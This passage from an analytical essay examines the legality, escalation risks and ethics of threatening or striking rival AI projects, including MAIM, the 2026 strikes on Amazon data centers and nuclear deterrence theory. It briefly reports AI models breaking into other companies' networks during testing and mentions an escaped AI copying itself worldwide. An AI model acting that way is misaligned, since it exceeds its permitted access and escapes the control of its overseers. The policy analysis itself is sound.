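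They are much more permissive about quiet sabotage. They argue that corrupting a Chinese developer's training data would usually fall below the level of force, and would be unlawful mainly if the United States were trying to dictate choices that China is entitled to make for itself. Sabotage that silently delays a project might be lawful, but MAIM depends on adding the message "stop, or we will do worse", which makes the same sabotage look a lot like coercion. The line between sabotage and force is also unsettled. The National (2026) reports that a UN working group spent five years discussing the rules for cyber operations, then, in response to objections, dropped a sentence clarifying when an operation counts as force.

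### The Osirak resolution

The nearest precedent for bombing a data center is Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor in 1981. Israel said it had acted in self-defense. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter". The Council also recognized Iraq's right to develop technology for peaceful purposes and considered Iraq entitled to redress. All 15 Council members, including the United States, voted for the resolution.

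The resolution imposed no sanctions on Israel, and the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said the United States thought Israel had violated the Charter only because it had not exhausted peaceful means. A state that negotiated for a year before bombing a data center could argue that it had met this objection. But the Council also took into account that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. No comparable treaty covers AI, so a developer breaks no international rule by training a large model, but it also can't cite inspections that found nothing wrong.

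States have since become more tolerant of such attacks. The Council did not condemn Israel's 2007 raid on Syria's reactor. Senaratne and Mahingoda argue that the Begin Doctrine and the Bush administration's strategy stretched a narrow exception into a general license for preventive force. In 2026 the United States and Israel both wrote to the UN claiming that their attack on Iran was self-defense, though experts at the legal site Just Security think the attack violated Article 2(4). The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* goes further, saying Washington has abandoned any pretense of obeying the law. The US letter to the UN suggests that this is exaggerated, but a threatened government would be unwise to rely on the Charter for protection.

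### Nuclear weapons

The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) reports that the court told the UN General Assembly that threatening or using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict. But the court could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, in which a state's "very survival" was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president's casting vote decided it.

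The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) leaves open whether a state may lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, but only in self-defense. A state that feared a rival's superintelligence would naturally say that its survival was at stake. But the judges agreed unanimously that a nuclear threat or attack is unlawful if it breaks Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and fails to meet the requirements of Article 51. A training run that doesn't justify a conventional strike therefore can't justify a nuclear one, however frightened the state is. Under the opinion, threatening force is also illegal whenever using it would be. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the court chose not to judge the general policy of nuclear deterrence.

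### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

A separate body of law governs how states fight once a war has begun, whoever started it. Lawyers had a chance to apply it to data centers after Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that the first strike came on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In the United Arab Emirates, Shahed drones caused fires and power failures, and the firefighting did further damage. A drone that hit nearby seems to have damaged the site in Bahrain, and it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the site.

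Amazon divides each region into zones so that one can keep working if another fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the drones critically impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. People across the Gulf lost access to banking, payment and food-delivery apps. Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's Bahrain facilities again later in March and in April, according to SMEX, a digital rights group. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed the company's main hub there with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). The Bahrain region was effectively offline in mid-September, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

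Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security objects that an attacker has to establish that role before it attacks. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran also claimed the American military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. No public evidence confirms this, and the Pentagon normally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own bases. But Iran's suspicion is understandable, because Amazon has large contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

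Both sides seem to have adopted the tactic. Hickey and colleagues say American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5 in response. Iranian news agencies then listed dozens of facilities in the region as "enemy technology infrastructure" suitable for attack.

### What makes a data center a lawful target

A data center is a civilian object, and attacking it is unlawful, unless it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and damaging it would offer the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A building that processes military intelligence or runs AI for choosing targets would usually meet both conditions. A contract between the owner and an army is not enough, because the test depends on what the particular building does. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building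 as civilian.

Under this law, having trained a military model in the past does not make a data center a lawful target, according to Just Security, because destroying it would no longer disrupt anything. Planned military use can make it one, but Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* says the attacker needs reliable evidence of the enemy's plans. It is not enough that the building could be converted to military use, which is true of nearly every large data center. Pressure on the enemy's government does not count as a military advantage, so bombing a data center only to make a rival's leaders abandon AI research would be unlawful even during a war.

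The United States defines lawful military targets more broadly than most countries do. It would also allow attacks on objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, such as oil exports. If other countries accepted this definition, they could more easily justify bombing American AI companies, whose products earn a great deal of money.

If a data center qualifies as a target, the attacker still has to consider whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is hard to judge when hospitals, banks and an army all use the same data center.

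| Expected effect of the strike | Does it count against the attack? |
|---|---|
| Technicians die in the building | Yes |
| Civilian servers burn along with military ones | No, in the American and Israeli view; yes, in the Red Cross's |
| Patients die because a hospital loses its systems | Yes, if the attacker could foresee it |
| The hospital's records disappear | Disputed, because lawyers disagree about whether data is an object |
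| People can't reach their bank accounts | No, unless this leads to physical harm such as severe hunger |

An attacker often can't foresee that striking a data center will disrupt a hospital, because cloud companies don't disclose which customers are in which building. Backups make it even harder to weigh civilian harm against military gain. A strike does less harm if the hospital has copies of its records elsewhere, but it also achieves less if the army has copies of its own data.

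Experts disagree about whether Iran's strikes were lawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes. Just Security says they were unlawful if the sites had no present or almost certain future military use, but that too little information is public to reach a definite verdict. Iran's first explanation supports the harsher view, since it implied that the Guards didn't yet know what they were hitting.

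### Why wartime strikes are weak evidence

By March 1 Iran was already launching hundreds of drones and missiles at its neighbors, so aiming a few more at Amazon's data centers added little to the retaliation it could expect. It had already incurred most of *K*. A state that struck a rival's data center in peacetime would bring all the consequences of a war on itself. The Emirates and Bahrain also have no nuclear weapons.

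Iran also had a different aim, which was to hurt an enemy's allies and perhaps the enemy's military computing. It did not demand that anyone stop developing AI. The attacks tested the law on targeting, which applies only once a war has started, so even a court ruling in Iran's favor would not help a state justify starting a war over a training run.

### The case for stretching the law

Someone defending a strike could argue that advanced AI is not civilian. American forces reportedly kept using Anthropic's Claude during the war with Iran. David Deptula, a retired general quoted in Fortune (2026), says data is no longer merely commercial but "a strategic asset". If a company has agreed to supply its next model to an army, the site training that model might well be a lawful target in wartime. But this argument applies only to what a state may bomb during a war. It does not justify starting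 one, because rivals routinely build bombers and missiles, and building weapons is not generally considered an armed attack.

The stronger argument is about necessity. If a rival's superintelligence would leave a state unable to defend itself, any defense would have to come before an attack. Some lawyers have already argued for loosening the *Caroline* test for similar reasons. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to Britain's Foreign Office, proposed judging imminence partly by how likely an attack was, how large it would be, and whether the state would get another chance to prevent it. He was writing about terrorist groups, but the last two factors seem to fit AI better than they fit most threats.

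MIRI's draft agreement relies on a similar idea. The version of *Article XII* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, cites Article 51 and says that the scale and speed of the danger may require states to act before superintelligence exists. The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) say the draft mentions force so openly because some leaders may wrongly think that superintelligence would benefit them. The wording is meant to make those leaders expect narrow airstrikes as a last resort.

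Threatening force might be lawful among the agreement's members, since consent is one of the exceptions to the ban in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. The Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, so the draft's only legal argument for threatening a country that never signed is self-defense.

That argument is weakest on probability. In a 1997 dispute about a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. The case was about a different legal excuse, which does not cover aggression, but it suggests how much certainty judges might want. Experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would let one country disarm another. The case for legality is a reasonable proposal for changing the law, but few governments would recognize it as the law today.

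### One hypothetical strike

Suppose China learns in June that a company's training run in Indiana will finish in September and produce AI able to take over all of the company's research. The company has promised the finished model to the Pentagon. Another building on the site runs supply planning for the US Army and keeps records for a chain of hospitals. China demands a halt and Washington refuses. One night in July, Chinese conventional missiles destroy both buildings and kill 30 technicians.

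China had no right to use force. The United States had not attacked it and was not about to, and two months remained for talks. Its case would be stronger if China had waited until the last week of September and had intercepted an American plan to use the model to disable its missiles. Most of the justification would then come from the plan, because without it China would have only a forecast of what Americans might do.

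Under the law of armed conflict, China would have to justify its attack on each building separately. The supply-planning building was probably a lawful target, although destroying it achieved little if the Army had copies running elsewhere. Whether the training building was a lawful target is less clear and depends on how firm the Pentagon's order was. The 30 technicians were civilians, and China had to weigh their deaths against the military advantage it expected. If patients died because the hospitals had no backups, those deaths would also count, provided China could have foreseen them.

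Even if China chose its targets lawfully, it would still have started the war illegally. Its missile strikes would be an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter, so the United States could lawfully respond with necessary and proportionate force, for example against the bases that launched the missiles. The NATO treaty covers attacks on North America, so the United States could also ask its allies to help.

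## How could a threat against an AI project lead to nuclear war?

Even after a Chinese strike on the Indiana data center, neither government would want a nuclear war, and starting one would take several more decisions or mistakes. To see how those might happen, suppose the scenario starts again in June, but this time China tries sabotage before firing anything.

### From warning to nuclear alert

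China announces that it will act if the training run continues past July 15. Washington could end the crisis here by pausing the run for talks or promising that people will stay in charge of the company's research. But a president who paused the run would seem to be obeying a foreign threat, and China's leaders would find it hard to drop a deadline they had announced. The deadline also gives the company a reason to hurry. Mazarr argues that a country able to reach superintelligence before its rival strikes could then prevent the strike, so a threat might speed up AI development.

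In late July, Chinese hackers damage the site's cooling system and ruin two weeks of training. The United States might just repair the system, since nobody has died and the public may never find out. The danger is that American officials can't tell what the attack means. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which Chinese cyberattacks disrupt American transport, and notes that leaders would have to work out whether Beijing was signaling, preparing for war or starting one.

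Officials in Washington might not even be sure that China was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players acted as the president's top security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. The scenario has some basis in real events. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during testing (Sam Biddle, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, 2026). Officials in Washington could suspect China of something an American company's own model had done, and officials in Beijing could mistake an escaped American model for an American attack.

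By mid-August, training has resumed at the site. China can let its deadline pass without acting or use missiles. Fear of retaliation is the best reason to hold back, and a single raid would achieve little anyway. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. But the Americans have now found and fixed the vulnerability the hackers used, so China can no longer disrupt the training run covertly, and the run will finish in September.

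To strike a target in Indiana, about 10,000 kilometers away, China would have to fire from a submarine or ship, or use an intercontinental missile. Nobody can tell from a radar screen whether an intercontinental missile has a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and American officers would have about half an hour to decide which it was. Cruise missiles from a submarine would look less like the start of a nuclear war, but the submarine would have to come close to the American coast.

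Suppose China attacks a US AI project from a submarine and kills 30 technicians. The United States could sink the submarine, destroy a Chinese data center and declare the matter closed. A conventional attack on a nuclear power doesn't have to end in nuclear war, and nuclear-armed states have stopped at about this point before. In May 2025, India fired missiles at Pakistan after a terrorist attack in Kashmir, and the two countries exchanged missiles and drones for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Ukraine has repeatedly struck Russia, and Iran has struck Israel, without a nuclear response.

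However, India could stop after a few days and say it had punished the terrorists. China's aim is to prevent the United States from building something, so it would have to attack again whenever the work resumed. These attacks could continue indefinitely, and each round would give the other side another reason to attack missile bases and command networks.

As the raids continue, one side puts its nuclear forces on alert, either as a warning or to protect them. The other side can choose not to do the same, as Soviet leaders did in October 1973 when the United States raised its alert level to keep Soviet troops out of the Middle East. Such restraint would be harder if the alert looked like preparation for an attack. China has traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so putting its forces on alert could mean moving warheads to the launchers. American satellites might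 detect this, but US officials couldn't be sure whether China meant to protect the weapons or fire them.

After a warning, the crisis has to escalate through five steps to reach nuclear war: a cyberattack, a strike, retaliation, an alert and the first use of a nuclear weapon. If each step has a 30% chance of following from the one before, the overall chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If each has a 60% chance, it is about 7.8%. These figures are invented, but they show that doubling the chance of each step makes nuclear war 32 times as likely. Several mechanisms could raise more than one of these chances at once.

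### Shared power lines and satellites

James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, studies what he calls entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same equipment. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he pointed out that American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also help defend against conventional ones, and that some communications satellites serve both kinds of forces. An enemy might attack these satellites just to win a conventional battle, but the United States would see its nuclear warning system failing and might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

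Attacks on AI projects could cause the same confusion on the ground. An attacker may cut a data center's power supply instead of hitting the building, and American military bases get most of their electricity from the same commercial grid. Nuclear command posts have generators and batteries, so a blackout would not disarm the country, but it could make officers much more nervous about any other fault. In October 2010, a technical fault cut off normal communication with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for almost an hour. Officers found the fault and no crisis followed, but they might have reacted differently if Chinese hackers had been attacking power stations that week.

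China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If the United States bombed DF-26 launchers to prevent further conventional strikes, it might destroy part of China's nuclear force without meaning to.

Both countries could separate their nuclear and conventional systems more thoroughly, or agree not to attack those that serve both purposes. But separate satellites and networks are expensive, and a government may think that combining them protects its conventional forces, because an enemy who fears nuclear war will be more reluctant to attack those forces.

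### Fear of losing the weapons first

A government might also use nuclear weapons because it expects to lose them. Suppose its leaders score their losses as 0 if neither side strikes, 1,000 if the enemy strikes first, and 900 if they strike first, because their strike would destroy some of the missiles aimed at them. Striking first makes sense only if they think the chance of an enemy attack is above 90%. If AI located the enemy's launchers well enough to cut the loss from striking first to 400, they would strike if they thought that chance was above 40%.

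The other side knows this too. Schelling compared the situation to a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

In most crises this fear appears only after the fighting has become serious. In a crisis over AI it could be there from the start, because the dispute may be about whether the model will be able to find China's missiles. China's leaders wouldn't know whether the United States already had an early version working. If their communications failed during an American raid, they could easily take the failure for the model's first use.

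The weaker side would gain little from launching its whole arsenal. It is more likely to prepare to fire as soon as its radars show an attack, or to let junior commanders decide whether to launch, as one team did in the wargame about hacking nuclear command systems. Both precautions make the deterrent harder to destroy but also make an accidental launch more likely.

The danger is much smaller if Fearon is right that AI can't make a disarming strike reliable, provided that both governments know it.

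### A promise to respond

The commitment trap adds pressure at every stage, since leaders who have publicly promised to act lose something by not acting. But they can still choose not to act. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if Soviet missiles in Cuba shot down an American spy plane, the United States would bomb the site that fired. On October 27, 1962, Soviet officers shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. Kennedy decided not to retaliate, and the crisis ended the next day.

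Kennedy could wait partly because the plan was private, but in the Indiana case everyone would know that China's deadline had passed. A government that wants to remain free to wait should avoid naming a response and a date, but a threat against a training run has little force without a date.

### The report about a Chinese ship

All these mechanisms are more dangerous when leaders have the facts wrong. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and an intelligence report said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the American military planned to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's story as saying that armed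 troops were preparing to board and military planes were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the error.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had used the chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo list, and then used AI to write the report. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), a story in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN's account does not specify what the ship was really carrying.

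One of the sources told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration. In 1993 American warships followed a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, for weeks because of intelligence that it was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav military office. China was furious both times but did not go to war. These cases also show that intelligence agencies made such mistakes long before they had chatbots.

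But AI can turn scraps of evidence into a confident-sounding, well-written report within minutes, which leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. Shen Yi, a Fudan University researcher quoted by Feng, warns of the risk of putting speed ahead of checking. Biddle stresses that the chatbot misled the military while people were directly supervising the chatbot. People also caught the mistake, but only just in time.

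A false report about an AI project would be harder to correct than one about a ship's cargo. A boarding party would have found the error by inspecting the cargo. A missile would destroy the computers that could have shown what the data center was doing, so the attacker might never learn that it had bombed a harmless project.

### What models and games suggest

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the danger of a catastrophe may not make both sides cautious, though many people would expect it to. Tan models a race to deploy AGI in which a failure would ruin everyone, whoever caused it.

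In a simplified example, two countries can each deploy an AGI that has a 50% chance of working. If it works, the country that deployed it gains 100 and the other gets nothing. If it fails, both lose 1,000. Deploying first is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450, while waiting as the rival deploys is worth −500. Each country therefore deploys, even though both would be better off at zero if neither did. Raising the loss from failure to 10,000 changes the figures to −4,950 and −5,000. Deploying is still better by 50, because a country's loss from failure is the same whichever country deploys.

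Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which countries deploy AI even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region grows as the disaster gets worse. In the example, deploying has a positive expected value if the loss from failure is below 100. Above 100, both countries race even though they expect a loss. Tan also expects that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

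The result depends partly on the strong assumption that the rival will deploy whatever happens. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, both countries instead decide whether to race in the first place. Restraint can be stable in that model if the expected harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. In the example, if each country knew that the other would stop when it did, it would be choosing between 0 and −450. In the RAND model of mutual sabotage described earlier, "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes all make the race less stable, but RAND finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

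Tan also assumes that the loser ends up with almost nothing. This excludes the possibility that the loser could protect itself by threatening a nuclear second strike. If the loser's arsenal let it keep 60 of the 100, deploying first would be better by only 20 instead of 50. The incentive to race would be weaker, and a small gain in safety from waiting could outweigh it.

Tan's two remedies are private liability, meaning a loss that falls only on the country that deploys, and sharing the prize, so that coming second is less terrible. A threat to bomb whoever deploys first is a crude form of private liability. In the example, an expected loss of more than 50 for the first country alone would make waiting better. But if carrying out the threat led to a nuclear war that ruined both countries, the country that waited would suffer too, and the loss would cancel out of the comparison between deploying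 and waiting, just as the AI disaster did. By this logic, a threat of nuclear war is least useful against a rival that is certain somebody will deploy anyway.

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and technology companies competing over AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has grown over the years.

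A measure milder than a military threat can also start an escalation toward war. In a game held in Paris and described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players included former officials and AI researchers. But moderators decide much of what happens in such games, so the games are more useful for suggesting how a war could start than for showing how likely it is.

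### Do threats raise or lower the risk of nuclear war?

Supporters of deterrence compare it with an unrestrained race, which could also end in nuclear war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would make nuclear war more likely, and they list preventive war as one of five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, along with misuse and a takeover by misaligned AI. They prefer cooperation, but say that "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" could help prevent a race. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes other dangers that could arise without a threat against an AI project, such as autonomous weapons that escalate a fight before people can stop them.

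Critics argue that threatening an early attack makes a tense situation worse. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's AI work with near paranoia. Mazarr now adds that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Peace between the superpowers rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first pointless. Under MAIM, however, a state that has promised to sabotage its rival before it is too late has to keep asking whether it should strike now.

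Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, but it means they can't rely on the Cold War as evidence that their version would be stable.

Whether a threat would lower the risk of nuclear war depends largely on how often it would work. Suppose an unrestrained race has a 3% chance of causing a nuclear war. If a threat makes the rival stop, the chance falls to 0.5%, and if the rival defies it, the chance rises to 8%. The threat then lowers the overall risk only if it works more than two-thirds of the time. At the 35% success rate that Downes found for compellence, the risk would be about 5.4%, nearly twice that of the race. If the race carried a 6% risk, the threat would need to work only about 27% of the time.

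Nobody knows these figures, but the comparison helps explain the disagreement. People who expect a sudden shift in power think the race is already very dangerous, so they can justify even a threat that will probably fail. Mazarr and others who expect gradual change think the race is fairly safe and the threat is very dangerous. The evidence so far fits their view better, since neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have come close to attacking the other's AI projects.

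### Restraint, resilience and talks

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", which is nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would watch the other's progress closely and invest enough not to fall far behind. Most importantly, each would make itself hard to hurt by dispersing and defending its data centers and protecting its infrastructure against AI-driven attacks.

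Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He wants more transparency, but he also wants to hide and disperse AI facilities, which would make them harder for a rival to monitor. And if both countries keep investing to avoid falling behind, the race continues. The plan suits the gradual progress he expects. He says it has "shock absorbers" in case progress is sudden, but better cybersecurity would probably not reassure a state that thought it was about to lose everything.

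Under Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they change. It wouldn't need China's agreement or have to decide when a foreign training run had become intolerable. The strategy's main weakness is that it doesn't slow the race. It would also do little to stop another country from losing control of its AI, and it assumes that the countermeasures will be ready in time. A rival might see those countermeasures as an attempt to make it safer for the United States to attack.

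Talks could make any of these plans less dangerous. The AI channel that the American and Chinese leaders ordered in May 2026 would let officials ask about a suspicious project before acting on a report about it. CNAS recommends putting AGI on its agenda. But a channel doesn't oblige either government to stop a project, or even to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

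Asking the other government helps only if officials believe the answer. A call to Beijing in spring 2026 might have exposed the chatbot's mistake before the planes took off. But in 1993, when China truthfully told the United States that the *Yinhe* was carrying no chemical weapons ingredients, Washington didn't believe it until inspectors had searched the ship.

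## Can it be right to threaten nuclear retaliation to stop AI development?

A government that threatens a nuclear attack usually hopes the threat will work, so that nobody dies. If the threat fails, the government has to back down or kill an enormous number of people, most of whom had nothing to do with the dispute. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers argued about whether the hope of success could justify such a threat, with the Soviet Union in mind. Some of their arguments work less well for threats meant to stop AI development.

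### Intending to do wrong

The philosopher Gregory Kavka, in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people when it was too late to save the country. But the enemy has good spies and would probably discover a bluff, so the country must really intend to do it. Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation and defines it by four conditions:

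1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the act occurs.
2. This intention would very likely prevent the act.
3. The act and the punishment would both do very great harm, and the punishment would do about as much as the act or less.
4. If the act happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to punish it.

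Most people believe it is wrong to intend to do something you know is wrong. Kavka calls this the Wrongful Intentions Principle. Suppose a man plans a murder, but his intended victim dies of a heart attack first. We think he is as bad as a murderer, although he has killed nobody. The same seems true of a man who intends to kill his neighbor if the neighbor insults him again, but never does so because the neighbor doesn't insult him.

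Kavka thinks that in a special deterrent situation, it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do. He assumes that when a disaster would do grave injustice to huge numbers of people, we should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Forming the intention to retaliate meets that test, because it will very likely prevent the attack and so will probably never lead to retaliation. Unlike most intentions, which matter because of the acts they lead to, a deterrent intention matters because it changes what somebody else does.

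Kavka also concludes that a good and rational leader can't form the intention to retaliate, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. To intend it anyway, she would have to be irrational or stop caring about those reasons. This means a good leader would be unable to do the right thing here, even though a vengeful one could. To protect her country, the good leader might have to make herself worse, perhaps through reeducation that taught her to value revenge above innocent lives. Kavka found this hard to accept and admitted he saw no entirely satisfactory solution.

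The dissertation *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* avoids both conclusions by allowing no exceptions to the principle. If forming the intention is always wrong, then a good leader's inability to form it doesn't keep her from doing what is right, but it does leave her country more likely to be attacked.

### Would it make sense to carry out a failed threat?

David Gauthier argued in 1984 that retaliation itself is rational. As *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) explains his argument, it is rational to intend to retaliate because this is the best way to avoid an attack. Nobody can rationally intend something they know to be irrational, so retaliating must be rational too. Mark Vorobej objected that the intention is useful only before the attack. A rational leader would drop it afterwards, and an enemy could foresee this.

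David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), sided with Kavka. He argued that forming an intention today and launching missiles tomorrow are different acts, so the first can be right even if the second is wrong. If American officers really intended useless revenge, he thought they would be both benefactors of their country and "fiends in human shape", and he saw no need for a single verdict on them.

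Gauthier later changed his mind. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he imagines two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. One threatens to let it decay unless the other keeps helping. If the neighbor stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer worse off than if he had never made it, because he would rather maintain the lane alone than have no lane. But a farmer who gets help with his harvest by promising to help in return is still better off after keeping his word than if he had harvested alone. Gauthier concluded that it is often rational to keep such a promise, but not normally rational to carry out a failed threat.

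Suppose the United States promises China a share of the benefits of AI if China halts a project, and China halts it. Keeping the promise means giving up some of the benefits, but it still leaves the United States better off than if it had made no deal. If the United States instead threatens a nuclear attack and China goes ahead, carrying out the threat would be a disaster for both countries. On Gauthier's later view, the promise is more believable than the threat, although a government that ignored his advice would be tempted to keep all the benefits once China had halted.

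Lewis also denied that real nuclear deterrence was paradoxical. After a nuclear attack, a president would know very little about what was left. A counterattack might be useless, or it might destroy missiles the enemy had not yet fired and save what remained of the country. The president could therefore intend to retaliate only if doing so seemed likely to do some good, and Lewis thought this intention was frightening enough to deter the Soviet Union.

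His solution is much less useful for AI. Suppose a rival finishes building a superintelligence despite a nuclear threat. If the AI is safe and its owners are peaceful, a nuclear attack would kill millions for nothing. If it has escaped and copied itself around the world, destroying cities probably wouldn't stop it. An attack might do some good if the rival were about to use the AI for conquest, but then the reason for attacking would be the conquest. A leader who intended to retaliate only when it would help would have little left to threaten once training was over.

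### An absolute rule against intending to kill

The Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez concluded in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) that deterrence was unjustifiable. They accepted that it had helped prevent a war with the Soviet Union, according to *Just Say No*, a review in Crisis Magazine. The New York Review of Books quotes them as saying that morality required the West to oppose the Soviets. But they thought that deterrence depended on a willingness to destroy cities, and that morality absolutely forbids intending to kill innocent people, even conditionally. Grisez had already argued in *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence* that no expected consequence of giving up the deterrent could justify keeping it.

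On this view, threatening cities to stop an AI project would be wrong even if it were certain to save everyone on Earth. Aiming the missiles at military bases instead wouldn't make the threat acceptable if it still relied on the rival's fear of losing its people.

In a review of the book, James Turner Johnson objects that it turns a principle with historical and practical origins into an absolute moral rule. McMahan (1985), who himself opposes nuclear deterrence, makes a different objection in *Deterrence and Deontology*. If the ban on the intention is absolute, keeping the peace for decades by deterrence is just as wrong as fighting a nuclear war, which hardly anyone believes. Even the American Catholic bishops, who condemned any intention to kill the innocent, gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". If the ban is not absolute, good enough consequences can outweigh it.

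McMahan also thinks the argument focuses on the wrong thing. He imagines two countries threatened by the same enemy. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have moral doubts, so they avoid deciding. The enemy senses their hesitation and is more likely to attack. To add some numbers, suppose Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and a 90% chance of retaliating if it is, while Incertia's chances are 5% and 40%. Sinceria then has a 0.9% chance of using nuclear weapons and Incertia a 2% chance, so it would be odd to condemn only Sinceria.

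McMahan prefers the principle that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing wrong or to support a policy that risks wrong being done in your name. The strength of this objection depends on how large the risk is and what the policy achieves. This seems a better way to judge a nuclear threat over AI, which would add to the situations in which nuclear weapons might be used.

### Bluffing

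A leader who secretly does not intend to retaliate seems to avoid the moral problem. McMahan agrees that in some circumstances bluffing would be a duty. In his example, a head of state has sole control of the weapons, is certain never to use them, and can hide this from everyone.

In a real government, a leader who is bluffing about nuclear retaliation still needs many officers who are ready to fire when ordered, because the enemy would soon find out if they weren't. Those officers intend to retaliate even if the leader does not. Politicians in a democracy also can't campaign on a promise to bluff, so citizens who vote for deterrence are authorizing real retaliation.

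President George H. W. Bush kept his 1991 bluff against Iraq secret until the war was over, but that war lasted only six weeks. A bluff meant to stop AI development might have to last for years, through several elections, while the rival tested it with one small step after another.

A bluff can also kill people, even if the bluffer never intends to carry out the threat. If the rival believes the threat, it may put its own nuclear forces on alert or strike first.

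### Supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer accepts that killing innocent people is wrong but thinks a country may do it in a supreme emergency, when it faces a danger that is close and horrifying. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that Britain could justify bombing German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed near and Britain had no other effective way to hit back, but not later, when Germany was losing.

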